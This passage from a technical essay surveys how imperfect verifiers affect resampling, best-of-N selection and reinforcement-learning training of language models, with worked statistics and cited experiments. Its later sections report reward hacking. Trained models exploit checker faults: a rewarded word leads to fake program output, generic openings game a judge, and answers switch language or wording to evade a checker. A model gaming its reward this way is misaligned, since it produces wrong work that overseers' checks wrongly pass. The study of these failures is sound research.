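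Subgroups are harder to choose because intuition about them can be wrong. Sadmine and colleagues expected few mistakes in won positions where the opponent's last pawn was under attack, since a human player would normally take it. Calculated from their counts, the error rate of Stockfish's network with a rook against a pawn was about 1.2% when the pawn was under attack and 4.5% when it was safe. With a queen and a rook against a pawn, the network erred more often when the pawn was under attack (0.39%) than when it was safe (0.08%).

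Each subgroup also needs enough tests. Bounding one false-acceptance rate at 1% requires 299 bad cases, all correctly rejected, so doing this for 20 subgroups requires about 6,000. But if each of the 20 conclusions has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one wrong conclusion is quite likely. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the engineer can allow each a 0.25% chance of being wrong, which raises the requirement to about 600 bad cases per subgroup, or 12,000 in all.

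Since nobody can list every subgroup in advance, an evaluator should also search for errors directly, as Phan and colleagues did for missed unsafe states. A search can give a very different picture from an ordinary test. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for king and rook against king whose weights encode hand-derived rules. Against one optimal defender, it forced mate in 61.79% of cases. Against every possible defence, the figure was 8.66%. An optimal defender makes the moves that would hold out longest against perfect play, and those aren't necessarily the moves that expose a flawed attacker. (A second version of the network, with the exact distance to mate built in, always won, so the errors came from the rules and not from a limit on what such a network can represent.)

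Some errors can be found without an oracle. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a board and its mirror image, or a position before and after a forced move. If the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

The method measures an error rate when one verdict of such a pair is certain. One audit that Gupta and Joshi describe rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, all of which an answer checker should accept. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so a test set with only smaller answers would not have revealed the error.

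## Picking the candidate that the classifier accepts

Many systems use a checker to choose among several candidates. In resampling, a generator produces candidates one at a time, and the system returns the first one that the checker accepts. In best-of-N, the generator produces N candidates, the checker scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. False acceptances are a bigger problem here than when the checker judges a single candidate, because each new candidate is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong one.

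These methods are attractive because even a mediocre generator often produces a right answer if it makes enough attempts. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On the MATH competition problems, it succeeds on 27% of attempts on average, but with enough attempts it produces at least one right answer to 98% of the problems. Picking out the right answer is difficult, because returning the model's most frequent answer solves only about 43% of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

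### Why extra attempts don't make an accepted answer more reliable

On each attempt at a problem, the checker either passes a correct candidate (with probability a), passes a wrong one (with probability b), or rejects the candidate, in which case the system tries again.

a = success rate × (1 − false-rejection rate)

b = (1 − success rate) × false-acceptance rate

A failed attempt doesn't change these probabilities for the next one. So a candidate that passes is right with probability a ÷ (a + b), whether it passes on the first attempt or the thousandth. This is Bayes' rule again, with the generator's success rate as the base rate. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. If the system gives up after N attempts, it returns a right answer with probability

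a ÷ (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

This grows with N but never exceeds a ÷ (a + b). The table uses a generator that succeeds 10% of the time and a checker with both error rates at 1%.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Share of returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.9% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 39.9% | 3.6% | 56.5% | 91.7% |
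| 20 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% |

The ceiling hardly matters when N, the number of attempts, is small. Iyengar proves that the loss is at most N times the false-acceptance rate, compared with a checker that has the same false-rejection rate but never accepts a wrong answer. With five attempts and a false-acceptance rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points.

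*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ceiling through the Youden index J. Unlimited resampling closes a fraction p × J ÷ (a + b) of the gap between the generator's success rate p and 100%. In the example, that fraction is 91%, so accuracy rises from 10% to 91.7%. Resampling gains nothing when J is zero, and it does worse than returning the first candidate when J is negative.

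False rejections mainly waste time. If the checker in the example rejected half of all right answers, the ceiling would fall to 85%, and the average number of attempts would rise from 9 to 17. A proof checker that never passes a wrong proof has a ceiling of 100%, even if it rejects many correct ones. Most errors in hand-built checkers may be false rejections. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of the checkers in a test suite for coding agents, which found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. But people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass, so the audit may have missed more of the false acceptances.

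### Programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, each with a few unit tests. The original tests served as the checker and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the oracle, so a false acceptance was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. In one task, the goal was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

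The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models, and older ones such as Vicuna and CodeGen. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single unchecked attempts, so no amount of resampling could bring those models level with GPT-4o. The effect came largely from 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, whose tests were poor enough that more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong.

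This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that the tests pass 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of Vicuna's, which Iyengar presents as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are right. If Vicuna is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, then out of 1,000 programs each, about 14 of Vicuna's 114 accepted programs are wrong (12%), compared with 40 of GPT-4o's 910 (4%). The stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

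Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts to allow when wrong answers are penalized. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. The score did not include computing time. The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a 4-point penalty, it was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. If the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

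The optimal number of attempts is low because problems differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a given problem has the same chances. The easy problems get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where wrong answers are more common. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. This gives the following chances.

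| Attempt | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a right one, a third attempt does more harm than good, so the best number of attempts is two. The best number is one if the penalty is twice the reward, and zero if it is ten times the reward. With no penalty, unlimited attempts raise the share of tasks solved correctly from 56% to 72%. The ceiling is therefore constant for each problem, but the average reliability of the answers returned across a mixture of problems falls as the limit on attempts rises.

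The best number of attempts also varied between models. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. For those models, the best number was much higher when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The "fewer than ten" result therefore applies to particular models, tests and penalties.

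Later work supports measuring the best number of attempts for each case. Iyengar's method estimates the success and error rates from a small labelled sample, then chooses the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. Across problems in mathematics, science and code, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible allocation. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell short of that allocation by 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

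The extended tests are themselves imperfect, however. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that they were correct and argued that any error would make the true gaps larger. That is true if the extended tests accept wrong programs, but an audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that they also reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection in which only about half of the apparent false acceptances on MBPP were really wrong. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 28 MBPP tasks where the extended tests failed every program that passed the original tests, but less obvious defects may remain. The real ceilings on MBPP are therefore probably higher than reported.

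They also left open what happens when a language model writes the tests, which is common because human tests are rarely available. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied cases where the generator and the test writer share a false premise about the task. With 64 candidates to choose from, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and helped only modestly on MBPP, since additional tests based on the same false premise pass the same wrong programs.

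### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In mathematics, the usual check compares the final answer with a reference. If the user needs a valid solution, this check also accepts some wrong ones, because bad reasoning can end in the right number. Wang and colleagues had people read solutions for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, ignoring slips that didn't matter.

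One problem required the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gave the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer was still right because the whole-number part of both is 3. In another case, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps for solving a problem from the AIME, a hard American school competition, then stated the correct answer without carrying out any of them.

The study tested six Llama and Qwen models, with a learned reward model choosing among up to 256 candidates per problem. Both the automatic and human accuracy scores usually rose with the number of candidates, but the gap between them persisted. Among solutions that reached the right answer, a larger share were flawed on harder problems. This share was also larger for general-purpose models than for models trained for mathematics. On the AIME problems, it was lower even for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model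 than for Llama 3.1 70B.

The usual estimate of what a perfect checker could achieve is also too high, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the N candidates has the right final answer, even one reached by faulty reasoning. When people also checked the reasoning, much of the estimate's advantage over the reward model's choices disappeared.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the newer models that reason at length before answering, and they used at most 100 problems from each benchmark. The rates they reported may not apply to current systems.

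They found the same gap in searches that apply a learned checker after every step instead of at the end. In these searches, seemingly harmless checker errors can also grow during generation until standard search methods fail badly, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows.

### The strict end of the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a learned checker's error rates at every threshold on its score. The vertical axis is the share of good cases that the checker accepts, and the horizontal axis is the share of bad cases that it accepts. Accepting everything gives the top right corner, and rejecting everything gives the bottom left. The checker's 99% accuracy describes a single point on this curve.

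An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by the point's height divided by its horizontal distance from zero. This is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards that corner, and the slope of the line approaches the slope of the curve at the corner itself. If that slope is m and the generator's success rate is p, the accuracy of resampling approaches

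m × p ÷ (m × p + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, the limit is 91.7% for a slope of 99 and 53% for a slope of 10. If some good cases score higher than any bad case, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. With very many candidates, the selected candidate nearly always scores close to the maximum, so the checker's ability to separate right from wrong at ordinary scores hardly matters.

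Suppose 1,000 candidates include 100 right ones, and a checker with both error rates at 1% accepts 99 right candidates and 9 wrong ones. The limit depends on where those nine rank among the accepted candidates:

- If they have the lowest scores, a higher threshold removes them, and best-of-N approaches 100%.
- If they are spread evenly, no threshold helps, and the limit is 91.7%.
- If they have the highest scores, best-of-N reaches about 74% with some 24 candidates and then declines. With 500 candidates drawn at these rates, at least one such wrong answer is almost certain to be among them, and the accuracy is about 1%.

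All these checkers are 99% accurate at the usual threshold, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. Testing them with two candidates would barely distinguish them either, because the gain from a second candidate depends only on the area under the ROC curve. The resulting accuracies would differ by about 0.2 percentage points.

Dorner and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Whatever accuracy an engineer observes up to some number of candidates, some checkers consistent with it eventually reach 100% and others eventually fall to zero. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, the accuracy can't fall, but it may stop improving at any point.

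Experiments to test the theory used Llama and Qwen models as generators and checkers. On individual questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, predictions from the measured ROC curves closely matched the observed accuracies. Across all of GSM8K, checkers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few candidates, and their performance differed only with more candidates. For the same average number of candidates, resampling did better than best-of-N, but the advantage disappeared as the number grew.

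Two papers from October 2026 examine the top scores in more detail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the right answers and the highest among the wrong ones. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the kind with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Right answers with a higher average and a narrower spread therefore win at first and lose later. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

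N = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

where spread means standard deviation. With spreads of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, that is about 7 candidates if the averages differ by 1, and about 3,000 if they differ by 2. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that estimates the two bell curves from unlabelled scores. It assumes that the group with the higher average is the correct one.

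*Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same ordering for a wider class of score distributions. Tail heaviness matters first, then the spread, and only then the difference in averages. The limit that best-of-N approaches depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers at extreme scores, divided by their overall ratio. This quotient is the slope of the ROC curve at the strictest thresholds.

An engineer who plans to use many candidates needs to measure how the classifier performs at low false-acceptance rates. This takes a lot of data because, at a rate of 0.1%, only about ten out of 10,000 wrong candidates score above the threshold.

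### Raising the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the generator, checker and threshold, and an engineer can change any of them. A stricter threshold raises the ceiling if the ROC curve gets steeper towards the strict end. For the powertrain network of Phan and colleagues, a stricter threshold removed about a third of the false acceptances with few extra false rejections. If that network were choosing among candidates, the odds that an accepted one was good would rise by a factor of about 1.5, but each accepted answer would take more attempts. For checkers that produce a score, Iyengar attributes the higher false-acceptance rates for strong generators to threshold calibration, so a threshold chosen for one generator may not suit another.

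Scores must also be fine enough to separate the best candidates. If a checker gives whole numbers from 0 to 10, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches that of the candidates scoring 10 as N grows, and no threshold can divide that group. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria all made a language-model checker better at choosing among agents' long action sequences.

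A better generator also raises the maximum accuracy that selection can reach, because its success rate is the base rate of correct candidates. The gain is smaller if its mistakes are harder for the classifier to catch, but stronger models still reached higher accuracy in the results of Stroebl and colleagues.

Adding a second generator of similar strength may help less. It helps only if it does better on the problems where the first keeps failing, and different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Ten attempts by the Llama model produce at least one right answer 61% of the time, rather than the 96% expected if all the problems were equally hard for it, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

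The largest measured gain comes from combining many weak checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 100 answers per question and scored them with 33 open language models and reward models. Its method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate checkers. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

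| Method of choosing | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

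The plain average barely improved on the first answer, while Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect choice.

Weaver learns the weights from almost no labelled answers. If two checkers err independently, how often they agree depends only on their error rates and the base rate. Weaver estimates the base rate from about 1% of the questions, then finds the error rates that best fit how often each pair agrees.

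The size of the gain is uncertain. Errors of language-model judges are often strongly correlated, which violates the independence assumption. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a version that groups questions by the observed share of right answers and fits separate weights for each group. That share wouldn't be available in deployment, so if the headline figures depend on this step, they overstate what the method can do in practice. Weaver also had trouble on a harder set of competition problems, where very few candidates were right.

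Running the whole panel on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single network of 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. The network kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by 99.97%. It replaces the panel just as a classifier replaces a model checker, except that its labels come from other learned checkers, so it can reproduce their shared errors.

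## Training a model on the classifier's verdicts

Developers of language models use checkers to train the model that generates candidates, as well as to choose among the candidates. The model answers questions, a checker passes or fails each answer, and training makes the passing answers more likely. If the checker passes some kind of wrong answer, the model may learn to produce that kind more often. The false-acceptance rate can therefore rise during training even though the checker stays the same.

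### Learning from a pass or a fail

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically between 4 and 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. A formula converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group.
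4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The formula is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of the four answers passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing answer has an advantage of +1.73, and the other three each have −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

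### Why random errors scale the signal by J

Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing and every right answer has the same chance of failing. A right answer then earns 1 − false-rejection rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-acceptance rate. The gap between them is

(1 − false-rejection rate) − false-acceptance rate = J

which is the Youden index. With an exact checker, the gap is 1.

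Let s be the model's chance of answering the question correctly. The average reward is then the false-acceptance rate plus J × s. A right answer's expected reward is J × (1 − s) above this average, and a wrong answer's is J × s below it. With an exact checker, these gaps are 1 − s and s, so random errors multiply the expected signal by J.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the speed for very small training steps. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

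rate of change of s = η × (J ÷ σ) × s²(1 − s)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so there are three predictions:

- If J is above zero, s rises towards 1, however noisy the checker is.
- If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and s drifts without direction.
- If J is below zero, s falls towards 0, and more training makes the model worse.

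At J = 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as with an error-free checker. A checker with both error rates at 1% has a J of 0.98, so random errors at that level would add only about 2% more steps.

This result is more favorable than the ceiling on resampling, because every update raises the generator's success rate. Random errors also have no pattern for the model to learn.

The prediction has limits even for random errors. If the model never answers a question correctly, s stays at zero, because there is no right answer to reinforce. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, s settles below 1, at a level that depends on J, so further training can't make up for the noise.

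The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the correct verdicts and flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Problems solved |
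|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory on both sides of zero. The experiment stopped while accuracy was still rising, so it can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

Rad and colleagues conclude from the two runs with J = 0.3 that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. But under their formula, this appears to depend on the model's success rate. At a success rate of 13%, σ is 0.19 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.44 when all are false acceptances, so learning is more than twice as fast with false rejections. The two speeds are equal at a success rate of 50%, and above that learning is faster with false acceptances.

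### How much random error training tolerates

The best-known evidence that an imperfect checker is good enough comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions passed and right ones failed. J was only 0.2, but Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. With flips on half of the questions, J was zero and the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow improvement.

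Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran more detailed experiments on short Python problems from MBPP. The score was roughly the share of unit tests that the model's programs passed. The main experiment flipped all the verdicts in a group of 16 programs together, with probability p. For Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 without flips. It stayed within one percentage point of that for every tested p up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above.

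Flipping every verdict in a group is a mild kind of error. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at flip probability p the expected advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J. Flipping programs' verdicts individually, by contrast, changes the ranking within the group. At a 10% flip rate, J is 0.8 in both cases, but the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with group flips and to 0.864 with individual flips. J alone therefore doesn't determine the loss, although the 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

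Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the best score in each run.

| False-rejection rate | False acceptance 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
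| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

In the grid, the trained model's score barely fell when the checker wrongly passed 30% of bad programs and wrongly failed 15% of good ones, but the paper cautions against relying on this result. All 25 settings used the same random seed, so the grid doesn't show how much results vary from run to run. Each figure is also the highest score reached during its run, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

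The grid can't show which kind of error is worse either. The experiment made two random decisions for each group, one for each kind of error. If neither occurred, the advantages were correct, and if both occurred, they were reversed. If only one occurred, every program got the same reward and the comparison disappeared. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probabilities of these three outcomes unchanged. (Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to reduce false acceptances first, but its revised version says that the results don't support any such preference.)

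This symmetry gives a rough idea of the noise. Settings that mirror each other across the diagonal should give practically the same result, but they differ by up to 2.6 points. Most differences in the upper left of the table are smaller than that, so only the decline towards the lower right is clear.

In the corner of the grid where both rates are 50%, J is zero, yet the model's score rose from 0.487 to 0.781. A separate penalty for failing to produce a block of code applied throughout, so the model could still learn to finish its programs in the right format. This may also explain some of the improvement elsewhere in the grid.

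Even the better-supported results of the main experiment are less precise than they look. At p = 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it leaves out variation between sets of problems because every training run was scored on the same 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim a general tolerance threshold. They also redrew the random flips each time a question came up, so none of their controlled experiments includes a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

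### Errors that the model can learn to produce

A trained classifier usually repeats its mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on the content of the question or answer. A trained network's errors are systematic, so a model trained on its verdicts can learn to produce or avoid the features that cause them.

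Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of several decimal numbers, which are trivial to check exactly. They added one known fault at a time to an exact checker, trained two models on its verdicts for 500 steps, and tested them on 500 new problems, using an exact check to grade the answers. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
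|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Fails half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Fails right answers written in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Passes wrong answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Passes any answer with a harmless opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
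| Passes any answer with a word typical of a method that fails | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but gets close to the result of exact checking. OLMo's run with random false rejections fits this description only loosely, because it was still more than 13 points short. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy falls.

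When the checker passed near misses, the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Training then plateaued because almost every answer earned a reward of 1, which left no reward differences within a group to learn from. The near misses did no further damage, because being approximately right doesn't conflict with being exactly right.

The collapse happened because the model learned a new method along with the word. It wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up output. Training rewarded this method every time, whatever number it gave, so the model abandoned the step-by-step arithmetic that had been working.

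Systematic false rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every answer in English, and at the start nearly all answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The difference arises because a model still has to produce a right answer, in a form the checker accepts, to get around a false rejection, whereas with a false acceptance it can earn the reward with a wrong answer.

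### What decides whether a model exploits an error

Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes produces. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never used the word that had caused the collapse, so its training went as if the checker had no fault. Models can exploit other errors, but not consistently. A checker that passed every answer within a certain range of lengths mostly just delayed training, because the model didn't learn to control the length of its answers well enough.

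The other factor is whether the feature is more common in right or wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this by the conditional advantage, the average advantage under exact checking of the answers that contain the feature. They chose 51 short phrases that each occurred in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers, and trained a separate model for each phrase with a checker that passed any answer containing it. Four of the results show the pattern.

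| Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |

The first two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers. The rarer one faded as the model learned to answer correctly without it, while the more common one came to dominate. Phrases associated with right answers caused a plateau whether they were rare or common, because the model learned to use them while learning to solve the problems.

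The second phrase also shows that the initial error rate is a poor guide to how much harm a checker will do in training. The checker had no false rejections and at the start wrongly passed only about 15% of wrong answers, so J was about 0.85. That is much better than the J of the checker that passed half of all wrong answers at random, yet that checker did little harm.

A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before. But accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo, apparently because the one-sided reward trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

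A model is less likely to learn to exploit a fault that works only some of the time. The word that caused the collapse had almost no effect when the checker passed it 50% of the time, and at 80% it caused a long delay or a lower plateau. This is probably because a model that is good enough can get more reward by doing the task properly than by using an unreliable trick, but it can't get more than it would from a trick that always works. This is one way a deterministic classifier is a riskier source of rewards than a noisy one with the same false-acceptance rate.

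Using the exact checker on some steps also helped. Using it on every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the rewarded feature alongside correct reasoning.

Faults that nobody planted can have the same effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to pass answers beginning with a generic opening. After training, 94% of the model's outputs contained only such an opening. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, the incomplete unit tests studied in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. The false acceptances didn't become more widespread during 800 steps, so the model doesn't seem to have found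 a general way to exploit them.

Some systematic errors, such as a wrong reference answer, affect only particular questions. The model can't trigger them elsewhere, but they can still do harm. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes research that re-examined an earlier finding that training on "100% incorrect" answers was only about 5% worse than training on clean data. Many of those answers turned out to be right, and when the answers were actually wrong, the loss was over 9%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

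The effect of a 1% false-acceptance rate depends on whether the wrongly accepted answers share a recognisable feature. A run like those of Egashira and colleagues produces 128,000 answers. If half of them are wrong, a 1% rate would reward about 640 wrong answers. These would make almost no difference if they were scattered at random, but if they share a feature, the model has about 640 chances to learn it, and the number grows once it does. However, the phrases in the experiment all started at 5% or more, and the harmful ones near that level faded, so the results don't show whether a model would pick up a feature as rare as 1%.

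### Accuracy on a test set and value as a reward

Engineers usually pick a checker by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is one such set, with 2,000 answers to 1,000 questions, half of the answers correct. The checker sees a reference answer and decides whether the given answer agrees with it. Gupta and Joshi report that training on the verdicts of judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than it started, while training on the verdicts of judges with 92% or more improved it. On VerifyBench, Qwen3-1.7B scores 81.1% and Qwen3-4B scores 92.0%, which is about the same difference. Gupta and Joshi's results don't show where between 81% and 92% training starts to help.

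Random errors can't explain the harm. When half of the answers are right, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so a judge with 81% accuracy has a J of 0.62. Lv and colleagues' model learned well even with a J of 0.2. Either the judges were much less accurate on the answers the model wrote during training, or the model learned to exploit their errors, or both.

A much more accurate classifier can also bring little benefit in training. *xVerify* (2025) presents a family of small language models trained to compare answers with references. On VerifyBench, three of them score between 82.5% and 92.0%, while Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based program, scores 67.0%. Yet Gupta and Joshi found that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a source of rewards. A plausible reason is that rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. A model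 in training can learn to use the expected format, which would leave fewer of these errors for a more accurate checker to fix.

Plesner and colleagues trained models to write code, using a language model to predict whether each program would pass its unit tests instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs that the smaller one passed were wrong. There was only one run per judge, and each judge was used to train a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, scores 92.0% on VerifyBench, but comparing an answer with a reference is presumably much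 easier than predicting what a program will do.

The same problem arises in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that researchers validate them in three ways: by agreement with human labels, by the performance of a robot trained on the verdicts, and by how the methods behave when something searches for their errors. Test-set accuracy covers only the first. Gupta and Joshi give an example where the measures disagree. A checker of reasoning steps withstood a direct search for inputs that would fool it, but a model trained on its verdicts still learned to exploit it.

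### Which models and tasks the evidence comes from

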